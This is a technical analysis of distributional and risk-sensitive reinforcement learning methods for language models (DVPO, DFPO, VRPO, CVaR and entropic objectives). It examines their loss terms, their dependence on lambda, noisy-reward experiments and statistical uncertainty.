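The upper-tail penalty applies only when the predicted tail is narrower than the target's, so "expansion" means restoring spread that the prediction lacks. When the targets vary between responses, the two penalties have opposite effects. If the target variance is 0.01 half the time and 0.03 otherwise, the lower-tail penalty lowers the predicted variance until it is no more than 0.01, while the upper-tail penalty raises it until it is at least 0.03. Noisy targets therefore give a narrower lower tail and a wider upper tail than accurate fitting would.

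### Two versions of the curvature term

The curvature term uses the second difference of neighbouring quantiles, $\Delta^2\theta_j = \theta_{j+1} - 2\theta_j + \theta_{j-1}$. This is negative when the gaps between quantiles shrink from left to right and positive when they grow. In the main text of the DVPO paper, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{avg}_{\text{low}}\,\Delta^2\theta\big) + \max\big(0,\ -\mathrm{avg}_{\text{low}}\,\Delta^2\theta\big)$$

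Both averages run over the lower tail, so the sum is the absolute value of the average curvature there. The loss therefore favours a straight lower tail and has no effect on the upper one. In the pseudocode, the second average runs over the upper tail, so the loss favours a concave lower tail and a convex upper tail, as Zhu and colleagues describe.

The formula in the main text is probably a misprint. The *DFPO* paper also describes a concave lower tail and a convex upper one, and its main text and pseudocode differ in the same way.

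Even the corrected version of this term treats the two tails symmetrically. A lower tail with values of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.35 is concave and incurs no penalty, because its lowest value lies far from the others, whereas one with values of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35 is convex and incurs a penalty. In the upper tail, the favoured shape has its highest value far from the others. The term therefore favours tails that thin out at both ends, as those of a normal distribution do.

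DVPO also averages the second differences before applying the penalty, and most of them cancel. For consecutive quantiles from $a$ to $b$,

$$\sum_{j=a}^{b}\Delta^2\theta_j = (\theta_{b+1}-\theta_b) - (\theta_a-\theta_{a-1})$$

The term compares the gaps at the two ends of the tail and ignores the quantiles between them. In DFPO, Zhu and colleagues removed this weakness by penalising each second difference separately.

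### The policy sees only the mean

The equality in the two-token example, where DVPO and PPO gave the same advantage, is general. Averaging the recursion over all 200 quantiles gives

$$\bar A_t = r_t + \gamma\,\bar\theta_{t+1} - \bar\theta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\bar A_{t+1}$$

This is ordinary generalised advantage estimation with the mean prediction $\bar\theta$ as the value. The equivalence holds exactly for every $\lambda$ and discount factor, because the recursion only adds quantiles and multiplies them by constants. Zhu and colleagues don't derive this result, but it follows from their two equations.

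DVPO's policy objective is therefore risk-neutral. If the value model predicts both means correctly, a token that leads to a guaranteed reward of 0.5 gets the same advantage as one that leads to a fair gamble between 0 and 1. DVPO is risk-aware only in how it trains the value model, and the terms in the value model's loss can affect the policy only by changing the mean prediction. The same applies to DFPO, which also averages its advantages before the policy update.

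Some of the terms do not directly affect that mean. Adding the same constant to every quantile does not change the tail variances, the second differences or the differences between heads, so the gradients of these terms with respect to the quantiles sum to zero. In the ten-quantile example, the shape penalty pulls 0.05 and 0.35 together by equal amounts, which leaves their average at 0.20.

These terms can still change the mean indirectly. All the quantiles share a network, so an update to the tails alters the features used to predict the others. Moving a quantile also changes its error and therefore its next gradient from the core loss. These effects could be useful, but they aren't the direct link between tail width and policy behaviour that the term "risk-aware" suggests.

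The calibration and mean-shift terms move the mean directly. Whether they move it in a useful direction depends on their targets, which depend on $\lambda$.

### Targets without any spread

At $\lambda = 1$ without discounting, the later predictions cancel in the recursion. With the reward $R$ arriving at the end, each quantile's advantage is $R - \theta_{t,j}$, and its target is

$$\theta'_{t,j} = \theta_{t,j} + \big(R - \theta_{t,j}\big) = R$$

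All 200 targets equal the observed reward, as in the bottom rows of the two-token table. This consequence, which the DVPO paper also doesn't mention, changes what several of the loss terms do.

The core loss still works because different responses earn different rewards. Quantile regression can learn the spread of these rewards from many single outcomes, although the Huber loss distorts the estimate.

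The upper-tail shape penalty disappears because the prediction can never be narrower than a target whose upper-tail variance is zero. The lower-tail penalty becomes the full predicted variance of that tail, which pushes its 20 quantiles towards a single value even if the outcomes vary. Only the lower-tail half of the asymmetry remains, so high values have no protection.

Calibration also stops preserving the tails. The lower-tail loss is the squared error between the average of the lowest 20 predictions and $R$, so over many responses it is smallest when that average equals the mean of $R$. For a prompt with a 70% success rate, this pulls the lower tail towards 0.7, although the worst 10% of outcomes are all 0. The upper-tail loss pulls the upper tail towards 0.7 as well, although the best 10% are all 1. The core loss counteracts both pulls, so the predictions end up between the values that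 the tail losses and the core loss would each produce alone.

The lower-tail term has a weight of 0.5 and the upper-tail term 0.3. If both tails are equally far from the mean reward, the lower-tail term pushes predictions up more than the upper-tail term pushes them down, so together they raise the mean prediction. The mean-shift term raises it further, so on these targets the terms meant to control risk make the value model optimistic.

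At $\lambda = 1$ without discounting, none of this changes the expected policy update, because the value model is then just a baseline, which affects only the variance of the updates.

### Smaller values of λ

With $\lambda$ below 1, a target also draws on the predictions for later tokens. If $k$ tokens follow the current one and there is no discounting, each quantile's target is

$$\theta'_{t,j} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda^{i-1}\,\theta_{t+i,j} + \lambda^{k}R$$

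The last term is the same for every quantile, so any spread in the target comes from the later predictions. If those predictions all have the same spread, the target's spread is $1-\lambda^k$ times that.

| Tokens still to come | λ = 1 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 40% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 63% | 99% | 100% |

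The final token's targets have no spread at any value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, most tokens in a long response have targets with nearly the full spread of later predictions. Calibration then works much more as Zhu and colleagues intend, and the mean prediction can influence the policy.

The upper-tail shape penalty applies only if the target's upper tail is wider than the prediction's, which usually requires later predictions to be more uncertain than the current one. On average, uncertainty about the final reward falls over the course of the response, so an accurate value model should trigger this penalty only occasionally. An inaccurate model whose predicted upper tail has collapsed would trigger it more often.

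The calibration and mean-shift terms can both raise the predicted value when the reward varies, but not when it is certain. Any resulting optimism would therefore not fully cancel out when tokens are compared, and a token that leads to a less predictable continuation may get a slightly higher advantage than it should. Taking the minimum over value heads creates the opposite bias when the heads disagree about an unusual continuation. The size of the optimism would depend on $\lambda$, $\delta$ and the risk-weighting formula.

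The DVPO paper doesn't state its $\lambda$ or discount factor. The training settings listed in *VRPO*, by Zhu and colleagues, and in *DFPO* also omit them. It is therefore unclear from these papers whether the experiments ran close to $\lambda = 1$, where the tail terms have almost no effect on the expected update, or further below it.

DFPO's theory agrees with the result at $\lambda = 1$. Zhu and colleagues prove that each distributional update multiplies the distance between any two starting predictions by at most

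$$\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda\gamma}$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, the contraction factor is zero at $\lambda = 1$ because the target no longer depends on the predictions. When $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda$ is below 1, the contraction factor is 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees convergence. This is less of a problem for text because every response ends with a known reward.

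The proof treats the target as a random mixture of short-range and long-range predictions, whereas the algorithm averages their quantiles. The same convergence bound holds for averaging, but averaging loses spread that a mixture would keep. For example, if one prediction is always 0 and the other is always 1, an equal mixture gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, while averaging the quantiles always gives 0.5. A value model that learns from averaged targets can therefore underestimate how uncertain an outcome is.

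### Which outcomes are the noisy ones

Zhu and colleagues attribute DVPO's advantage to how it handles noisy training targets. Random errors in the rewards make the value model's gradients vary, which destabilises PPO. Taking the minimum over heads steadies the targets by removing unusually high values, including genuine ones. DVPO's ceiling on the lower tail is supposed to remove unusually low values, while the floor under the upper tail keeps the policy from becoming too cautious.

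The paper supports this account with a plot of the predicted values at the first token of an answer. The minimum-based method's distribution collapses towards its lower end, while DVPO's is only slightly compressed at the lower end and has a long upper tail. This suggests that the loss can shape a distribution as intended, at least for that token, but it doesn't show that the shape improves the policy, which receives only the mean.

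Another set of plots shows the advantages that PPO, the minimum-based method and DVPO give to each token of an answer to a physics question. DVPO gives distinct advantages to words such as "nucleus" and "quarks", while the other two methods differentiate less between tokens. The authors attribute this to the richer training signal. Differences between token advantages can only come from differences between mean predictions, so the plots support a narrower claim, that learning the distribution may help the network predict the mean.

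Several arguments for DVPO are therefore sound. Averaging the heads reduces their independent errors without the pessimism of taking the minimum. Predicting 200 quantiles may train better internal features than predicting one number, and penalties on the tails may regularise those features. A more accurate mean improves the advantages when $\lambda$ is below 1 and makes the updates less variable at any $\lambda$. But the claim that DVPO bounds the policy's risk is unsound, because the policy's objective doesn't depend on risk.

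DVPO compresses the lower tail and preserves the upper tail, which makes sense if low outcomes are mostly errors and high outcomes are mostly genuine. With right-or-wrong rewards and a 20% flip rate, whether this holds depends on how often the policy succeeds.

| True success rate | Share of 0 rewards that are errors | Share of 1 rewards that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
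| 10% | 3% | 69% |

DVPO's asymmetry suits easy prompts, where most of the low rewards are mistakes. On hard prompts, however, it can preserve errors, because DVPO is designed to preserve high rewards and most of those are mistakes. The value model receives only the recorded reward, so it can't distinguish a good answer that the verifier wrongly rejected from a bad one that the verifier correctly rejected.

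Exploitable faults in the reward also appear at the upper end. If a reward model overrates long answers, their high scores look like the valuable outcomes that DVPO tries to keep, and all three heads learn to predict the inflated scores. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that extreme corruption or a badly specified reward can still harm DVPO, and that the number of quantiles and the risk threshold may need tuning for each subject.

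## What the DVPO experiments show

DVPO had the highest average score in all three of Zhu and colleagues' main comparisons. Its lead was very small in dialogue, the test closest to ordinary preference training, and larger on maths and science questions. Two related papers by the same group, *VRPO* and *DFPO*, use many of the same baselines, which helps in judging how reliable these leads are.

### Two kinds of noisy reward

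In the dialogue experiment, the policy acts as a phone assistant that answers calls on a user's behalf. The data is private and comes from Honor, a phone maker that employs some of the researchers. The policy and the reward model both started from Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained the reward model on 36,000 labelled examples, then trained the policy against it on 50,952 conversations. They left financial services, entertainment, transport and healthcare out of this stage and used them as out-of-domain tests.

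GPT-4o rated the results on three metrics, and the reported score is their average. Task completion measures whether the assistant achieved the user's aim, and ask completion measures whether it covered the details. Goal completion, despite its name, measures fluency, coherence and appropriateness.

To check GPT-4o's reliability as a judge, four professional annotators rated 1,110 conversations for goal completion. Their average was 4.526 out of 5, with individual annotators' averages ranging from 4.33 to 4.69. GPT-4o's average was 4.505. These similar averages don't show that GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on individual conversations, because a judge that gave every conversation 4.5 would have matched their average almost as closely.

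For maths and science, the noise came from the labels. Qwen3-8B answered each training question five times, and its most common answer became the label. The researchers kept a maths problem if at least three answers agreed and a science question if at least two did, which left 31,209 of 39,000 maths problems and 10,075 of 26,529 science questions. These wrong labels reflect the model's own mistakes, so they are more harmful than random flips.

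None of the result tables includes a run on correct labels or on labels with a different error rate, so the results don't show how much the noise hurt each method. DVPO might handle wrong labels better, or it might simply be a better version of PPO that would have the same lead on correct labels.

### A half-point gain in dialogue

The table gives the dialogue scores. Reinforce++ has no value model and normalises advantages over a whole batch instead of over one prompt's responses.

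| Method | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Average of all five subjects | Task completion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.73% | 86.14% | 86.26% | 71.48% |
| GRPO | 30.03% | 28.43% | 28.75% | 41.22% |
| Dr.GRPO | 51.67% | 57.58% | 56.39% | 38.06% |
| Reinforce++ | 87.87% | 82.85% | 83.85% | 63.92% |
| PPO | 84.20% | 85.45% | 85.20% | 71.82% |
| DVPO | 88.13% | 86.45% | 86.79% | 73.66% |

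DVPO scored only 0.53 points higher than the model it started from. It raised task completion by 2.2 points but lowered goal completion by 0.8. PPO beat it by 3.2 points in healthcare and 1.1 in financial services. The paper reports a DVPO score above 85% for financial services in its text but 82.73% in its tables.

The test also seems to include fewer conversations than the paper lists. The paper lists 380 for healthcare, but the healthcare task-completion rates of the starting model, PPO and GRPO are 77.2%, 82.5% and 33.3%, which correspond to 44, 47 and 19 out of 57. Most transport rates fit a total of 78, and most entertainment rates a total of 97. The paper's larger counts may be of single turns within a conversation. At these smaller sizes, each model's average task completion has a standard error of about 2 points. Even if the other two measures had no error, the overall average would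 have a standard error of 0.7 points, which is more than DVPO gained.

GRPO's collapse is far too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence about mean-based methods as a group, because PPO and Reinforce++ also optimise the average reward and both stayed within three points of the starting model. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a more likely cause, since Dr.GRPO, which leaves out that step, lost only about half as much.

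### Two other ways to change the value model

VRPO, which Zhu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, makes two changes to PPO's value model. The first is an information bottleneck. The model compresses the text so far into a vector $z$ with some random noise in it and predicts the reward from $z$ alone. Its loss is

$$-\log q(R \mid z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

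where the first term rewards accurate prediction and the second penalises whatever $z$ retains about the text $x$. The model therefore tends to drop details that don't help it predict the reward. The second change uses a frozen language-model layer to turn the value model's internal features into next-token predictions. Extra losses penalise uncertain or wrong predictions on the roughly 80% of tokens where they are worst, which keeps the features tied to the meaning of the text.

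The bottleneck alone cannot remove length bias, because $z$ keeps any information that helps predict the reward. In the dialogue runs, though, VRPO's average response length hardly changed, unlike PPO's.

DFPO, from February 2026, replaces DVPO's fixed list of quantiles with a flow, a learned rule that moves random numbers until they follow the distribution of rewards. In training, the model draws a starting number $x_0$ from a normal distribution and a target value $x_1$, picks a point between them, and learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ at that point. For example, if $x_0$ is −0.4 and $x_1$ is 0.8, the halfway point is 0.2 and the velocity is 1.2. To predict a distribution, the model moves 50 starting numbers along their velocities and sorts the results. A consistency loss keeps the paths straight so one step is enough, and further terms calibrate the tails much as DVPO's do.

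The single step undermines the reason for learning a distribution. Because $x_0$ and $x_1$ are drawn independently, the velocity that minimizes the main loss at the start of the path is the mean target minus $x_0$. One step from any starting number then lands on the mean, so all 50 predictions are the same. The tail terms may restore some spread. Zhu and colleagues say the single step approximates the flow's overall expectation, and they consider this an advantage because it filters out noise.

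### PPO peaked early in dialogue

The *DFPO* paper tracks the dialogue score during training. All methods started at 86.3%.

| Training step | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | Reinforce++ | PPO | DFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 32.8% | 75.9% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 56.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| 750 | – | 49.8% | 83.0% | 68.4% | 86.5% |
| 1,000 | 27.8% | 48.4% | 81.1% | 61.5% | 87.3% |

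The baseline scores at step 500 almost exactly match those in DVPO's dialogue table. Zhu and colleagues explain there that they compared models after a limited number of steps because some methods get much worse later. But the order of the methods depends on when training stops. PPO, the ordinary mean-based method, led at step 250 with 88.8%, two points more than DVPO's reported score and more than DFPO reached at any step. At step 1,000, PPO was 26 points behind DFPO.

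The *VRPO* experiments show the same pattern on a different split of the data. PPO reached 88.17% at step 50 and VRPO peaked at 88.13%. PPO then collapsed, while VRPO ended two points below its starting score of 85.87%. When Zhu and colleagues applied their changes to the reward model instead of the value model, the run ended at 47.67%.

This rise and fall is typical of overoptimisation. VRPO and DFPO prevented most of the later decline but didn't raise the peak. Preventing the decline is valuable to a developer who can't reliably tell when to stop training, but one who can have a trusted judge test the policy every 50 or 100 steps could keep PPO's best version instead.

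It is also unclear how hard it would have been to stabilise PPO by simpler means. The training settings listed in the three papers do not include a KL coefficient, and in the ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues, the strength of the KL penalty determined whether PPO overoptimised. Stability also does not require a better value model, since Reinforce++ has no value model and was still at 81.1% after 1,000 steps.

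### Maths and science scores

For the other two comparisons, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either the science or the maths questions and tested it on both subjects. The maths tests were MATH-500, AIME24, AMC23 and Minerva-Math. The science tests were GPQA (graduate-level questions), Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA (factual recall). The overall score is the average of all seven.

| Method | Science-trained: science | Science-trained: maths | Science-trained: overall | Maths-trained: maths | Maths-trained: science | Maths-trained: overall |
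|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.96% | 58.40% | 34.64% | 58.40% | 2.96% | 34.64% |
| GRPO | 3.08% | 60.29% | 35.77% | 59.26% | 3.30% | 35.28% |
| Dr.GRPO | 3.20% | 61.04% | 36.25% | 61.64% | 3.55% | 36.75% |
| Robust Bellman PPO | 3.56% | 60.74% | 36.23% | 60.56% | 3.22% | 35.98% |
| PPO | 2.76% | 63.27% | 37.34% | 58.40% | 3.16% | 34.72% |
| Reinforce++ | 3.61% | 63.31% | 37.72% | 61.35% | 3.72% | 36.65% |
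| DVPO | 3.83% | 66.48% | 39.63% | 66.45% | 4.04% | 39.70% |

The best evidence for DVPO is its consistency. It came first on all seven tests after science training and on five of the seven after maths training. It also had the highest average with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, scoring 34.47%, compared with 32.75% for Reinforce++ and 32.45% for PPO.

The split between in-domain and out-of-domain tests is less informative. Science training improved DVPO's maths score by eight points and its science score by less than one. PPO gained nothing on maths from maths training, but almost five points from science training. If the policies were learning the subject matter, training on a subject should have helped most with that subject. They may instead have learned a general habit, such as finishing an answer within the length limit or putting it in the expected format. A control run like Zhu and Kang's,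 which rewarded any answer in the required box, would show how much of DVPO's gain depends on rewarding correct answers.

### Which loss terms helped

The researchers added DVPO's loss terms one after another in the science-trained setting. The first row gives ordinary PPO for comparison.

| Value model's loss | Overall average | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 37.34% | 51.67% |
| Core quantile regression | 36.63% | 45.00% |
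| + agreement between heads | 38.02% | 51.67% |
| + tail calibration | 38.42% | 51.67% |
| + mean shift | 38.65% | 51.67% |
| + tail shape and curvature | 39.63% | 56.67% |

Predicting a distribution was not enough to beat PPO. With only the core loss, DVPO scored 0.7 points lower than PPO, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 200 quantiles give the network a richer training signal. The largest single gain, 1.4 points, came from a term that makes the three heads agree and has nothing to do with risk. Zhu and colleagues credit tail calibration with raising the maths average from 61.37% to 64.42%, but 2.4 of those 3 points came from the agreement term. The tail terms together added about 1.4 points to the overall average.

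In DFPO's ablation, the tail terms mattered even less. Flow matching raised the average by 1.7 points, while the loss on tail averages added 0.03 points and the curvature loss added 0.5.

The next table shows results for different values of two settings, the share of quantiles in each tail (the risk interval) and the number of quantiles. DVPO's main results use 200 quantiles and a risk interval of 0.1.

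| Setting changed | Overall average | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.63% | 56.67% |
| Risk interval of 0 | 36.44% | 45.00% |
| Risk interval of 0.05 | 36.97% | 46.67% |
| Risk interval of 0.2 | 37.41% | 46.67% |
| 50 quantiles | 37.02% | 46.67% |
| 100 quantiles | 38.38% | 55.00% |
| 500 quantiles | 37.64% | 46.67% |

The six alternatives average 37.31%, almost the same as PPO's 37.34%, so DVPO's advantage in this experiment depends on one combination of settings. Zhu and colleagues explain that a small interval suppresses too little noise and a large one distorts the distribution. DFPO's results also peak at 0.1. But the main results use the combination that scored best on these same tests, and picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates a method's advantage. The maths-trained and 1.7B results are a partial check on this because they come from separate training runs, but they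 use the same test questions.

The two ablations are also inconsistent. With a risk interval of 0, there are no tails to calibrate or shape, so the remaining terms should perform about as well as the core loss with head agreement, which scored 38.02%, but the run with that interval scored 36.44%. The terms may interact, or the 1.6-point gap may be variation between training runs.

### How much could be chance

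Much of the variation comes from AIME24, which has only 30 problems. When the risk interval rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall average falls by 2.2 points, and AIME24 accounts for 1.4 of them. For a test with $n$ problems and a success rate of $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The table applies this formula to scores typical of these experiments.

| Test | Problems | Typical score | Standard error |
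|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 50% | 9.1 points |
| AMC23 | 40 | 85% | 5.6 points |
| Minerva-Math | 272 | 30% | 2.8 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 90% | 1.3 points |
| Average of the four | | | 2.8 points |

The last row is the square root of the summed squares, divided by four. This figure is somewhat too high if the model attempted each problem more than once. Every AIME24 score is a multiple of 1/60 and every AMC23 score is a multiple of 1/120, so the researchers probably averaged two attempts at each AIME24 problem and three at each AMC23 problem. Repeated attempts could reduce the standard error to 2.0 points at best, because they don't add new problems.

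The difference between two models' scores would normally be more uncertain than either score, but all the models answered the same questions, so a hard test lowers every score and affects the difference less. If the correlation between two models' results on individual problems is 0.5, these two effects cancel, and the difference between their maths averages has the same standard error as a single average, 2.0 to 2.8 points. DVPO leads PPO by 3.2 points after science training, which is between one and two standard errors. After maths training it leads by 8 points, or about three to four standard errors, so chance in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain that lead.

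None of this includes the randomness of training, and DVPO's tables give one score per method. Zhu and colleagues repeated DFPO's science training with four random seeds and got overall averages between 39.74% and 40.25%. The main table uses the highest of the four. The narrow range suggests that DFPO trains reliably, but they report results from multiple seeds only for DFPO, and ranking two methods reliably requires knowing how much both vary.

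### Baselines that improve between papers

The *DFPO* paper reuses the baseline scores from the DVPO paper's science-trained table without change. In the maths-trained table, several baselines moved.

| Maths-trained, overall average | In the DVPO paper | In the *DFPO* paper |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.28% | 35.39% |
| PPO | 34.72% | 34.80% |
| Robust Bellman PPO | 35.98% | 35.98% |
| Reinforce++ | 36.65% | 38.10% |
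| Dr.GRPO | 36.75% | 38.23% |
| FlowRL | – | 38.78% |
| DVPO | 39.70% | – |
| DFPO | – | 39.34% |

Reinforce++ and Dr.GRPO each gained about 1.5 points overall and 2.5 on the maths tests. The gains could come from better tuning or a new run, but they are as large as many of the differences that the papers interpret. They halve DVPO's lead over the best of its original baselines, from 2.95 points to 1.47. DVPO leads FlowRL by 0.92 points. FlowRL trains the policy to match a distribution of rewards instead of maximising the reward.

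DFPO builds on DVPO, but its tables don't include DVPO's results. Comparing scores between the two papers, DFPO is 0.6 points ahead after science training and 0.4 behind after maths training. With Qwen3-1.7B, it is 0.7 points behind. These gaps are too small to show that DFPO's flow improves on DVPO's quantiles.

VRPO's average of 38.14% combines maths scores after maths training with science scores after science training, so it is not directly comparable with either method's average. This is clear from the PPO scores in VRPO's table, which match those in the DVPO tables. DVPO's scores would average 39.61% if combined in the same way.

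VRPO has a test that the other two lack. Zhu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on majority-vote maths labels, because of doubts about maths results with Qwen models. Only 42.33% of the labels were right. Every method ended below its starting score, but VRPO's better value model limited the damage. VRPO finished at 24.85%, compared with 23.88% for GRPO and 22.79% for PPO.

### Science scores below guessing

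GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model that knew nothing but guessed on every question would score about 25%. Every method in DVPO's tables scored between 2% and 6%, which weak knowledge alone can't explain.

The most likely explanation is how the researchers asked the questions or checked the answers. A score of a few per cent would be possible if they removed the options and required a written answer. A strict format check could also produce a score that low, and the *VRPO* paper mentions that its models had to use specific answer formats.

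The training data also suggests that many of the model's answers may have been missing or in a form that the researchers couldn't match. Many questions in SuperGPQA, the science training set, have ten options. Five random guesses among ten options would include at least two matching answers 70% of the time, but only 38% of the science questions passed this test.

Until this is clear, the science scores can't support a claim about scientific reasoning. DVPO scored 4.71% on GPQA and PPO scored 2.17%, a difference of roughly 14 right answers out of about 550, which better formatting could produce. The overall averages are affected too, since three of the seven scores in them hardly vary.

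### The worst-case baseline

The only worst-case method in the experiments is the PPO variant based on the robust Bellman operator. It beat PPO by 1.3 points after maths training and trailed it by 1.1 after science training, but either gap could be due to chance. The dialogue experiment was the only one with a learned reward model, and Zhu and colleagues give the method no score there because its responses were often long and incoherent and broke the required format.

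This baseline may also have been unusually pessimistic. The DVPO paper describes it as taking the minimum over several value heads, and the *DFPO* paper describes it as taking the minimum over 200 predictions. The two papers report identical scores, so both descriptions probably refer to the same runs. The lowest of 200 independent, normally distributed estimates is on average about 2.7 standard deviations too low, compared with 0.85 for the lowest of three. If the 200 predictions are instead quantiles of one distribution, the minimum is close to the worst outcome in that distribution.

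The papers also disagree about DVPO's stability. The DVPO paper describes its training as stable and its value estimates as tightly concentrated. The *DFPO* paper calls DVPO severely unstable and reports that its advantages for the tokens of one answer range from −5.3 to 19.1, while PPO's highest is 0.76. Large, erratic advantages would harm the policy whether or not the method was too cautious. A fairer test of over-conservatism would compare the mean, a low quantile and the minimum of the same small set of value heads.

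## Methods that put a risk measure in the training objective

DVPO changes how the value model learns, but its policy still maximises the average reward. Other methods train the policy on a different objective, such as the average reward of its worst responses. Safety research mostly uses cautious objectives that train against the worst outcomes, while reasoning research uses risk-seeking ones to keep rare successes from disappearing.

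### Two objectives and their updates

A policy trained on CVaR maximises the average reward of its worst responses, which make up a share $\alpha$ of the total. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, derive the gradient as a special case of a more general result:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(q_\alpha - r(y),\,0)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

Here $q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$ quantile of the rewards. The update makes each response with a reward below $q_\alpha$ less likely, in proportion to the shortfall, and is unaffected by responses with rewards above it.

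The entropic objective uses every response but weights them exponentially:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa r(y)}\big]$$

With $\kappa$ close to zero, this is the mean. As $\kappa$ grows it approaches the highest reward, and as $\kappa$ becomes more negative it approaches the lowest. The sign therefore determines whether the policy seeks risk or avoids it. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, show that only the advantage in the policy update has to change. For $N$ sampled responses it becomes

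$$A_i = \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{e^{\kappa r_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{\kappa r_j}} - 1\right)$$

Suppose four responses to a prompt earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The table gives the value of each objective and each response's weight in the update. Subtracting the average from the CVaR weights makes them comparable with the others without changing the expected update.

| Objective | Value | Weight of each failure | Weight of the success |
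|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 80% | 0.06 | −0.31 | 0.94 |
| Entropic, κ = −2 | 0.12 | −0.14 | 0.41 |
| Entropic, κ = 2 | 0.48 | −0.31 | 0.92 |
| Entropic, κ = 8 | 0.83 | −0.12 | 0.37 |

With CVaR at 50%, the one success contributes nothing to the gradient, because the worst half of the responses all earned 0. When rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the success rate is $p$, CVaR at level $\alpha$ equals $1-(1-p)/\alpha$, or zero if that is negative. Its gradient is therefore zero on any prompt with a success rate below $1-\alpha$, and $1/\alpha$ times the gradient of the mean reward on every other prompt.

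In every row with an update, the success has three times the weight of a failure, because the weights sum to zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, these objectives can't change which responses to a prompt become more likely, only how much each prompt counts. The next table shows the size of a prompt's update relative to its size under the mean objective.

| Success rate on the prompt | CVaR, worst 50% | Entropic, κ = −2 | Entropic, κ = 2 |
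|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.45 | 2.42 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| 75% | 2 | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 2 | 2.42 | 0.45 |

A risk-averse objective applied over the responses to each prompt gives more weight to prompts that the policy already answers well, while a risk-seeking one gives more weight to those it usually gets wrong. With graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores, these objectives can also change which responses become more likely.

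Cautious risk-aware methods are closely related to worst-case ones. In *DARC*, a method for choosing among finished responses, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the entropic objective with a negative $\kappa$ equals a worst-case average. The worst case is the reweighting of the outcomes that minimizes their average plus a KL penalty for changing the weights. In the example with $\kappa = -2$, this reweighting cuts the success's weight from 25% to 4%.

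### Training against harmful responses

An average can hide rare harm because many safe responses offset one dangerous response. Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed risk-averse RLHF, which trains a policy on CVaR at a fixed $\alpha$. But the right $\alpha$ depends on the use, since medical advice needs more caution than creative writing. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes $\alpha$ an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution after training.

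During training, each prompt comes with a randomly drawn $\alpha$, and the policy maximises CVaR at that level. The reward includes the usual KL penalty. A small network uses $\alpha$ to mix five sets of adjustments to the policy's attention parameters, which adds about 1% to the size of a 70-million-parameter model.

Another network predicts the quantile for each prompt and $\alpha$. It learns from an equivalent form of CVaR,

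$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - r,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

As in DVPO's quantile regression, errors in the two directions count unequally, so the threshold $\eta$ settles at the $\alpha$ quantile of the rewards.

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a very small model. One of the three tasks uses prompts from a safety dataset, and a separate model scores how harmless the responses are. The table gives the average score of the worst responses at four levels, from the worst 20% to the worst 80%, where higher is safer. They did not train the conditioned policy at these four levels.

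| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Trained at α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 7.49 | 8.87 | 9.10 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| A separate policy for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

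The conditioned policy nearly matched four separately trained fixed policies. The most cautious of the four scored higher than the least cautious at every level, including the worst 80%, so caution did not measurably lower the score here. But the score measures only harmlessness, and a policy that refused everything might do well on it. A test of over-conservatism would also need to measure helpfulness.

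On a second task, completing film reviews, the policy trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ does seem to perform worse than the one trained at $\alpha = 0.9$, averaging 0.79 on its worst 80% of responses compared with 0.89. However, the standard deviations across five runs are about 0.25, and the figures for the 0.9 policy are hard to reconcile. It averaged 0.49 on its worst 40% and 0.69 on its worst 60%. If both figures describe the same outputs, the responses between those two levels averaged 1.09, but the score is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

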